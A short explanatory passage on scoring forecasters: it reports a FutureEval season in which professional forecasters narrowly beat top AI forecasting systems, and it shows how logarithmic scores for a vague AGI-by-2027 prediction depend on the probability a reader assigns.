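The fairest way to compare forecasters is to have them answer the same questions on the same day, but even that may not show who is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 93% of the time. The professionals' leads of 11 to 20 points in three earlier seasons were statistically significant, so the method can detect larger differences. LEAP comes closest to such a comparison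 between experts and superforecasters on AI, but most of its questions are still open.

Aschenbrenner's forecast can't be scored against the others without a probability. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which one reader might take to mean 30% and another 70%. If AGI arrives by 2027, his logarithmic score would be −1.20 on the first reading and −0.36 on the second. A forecaster who had said 50% would score −0.69, so whether Aschenbrenner did better or worse would depend on the probability a reader assigned him.
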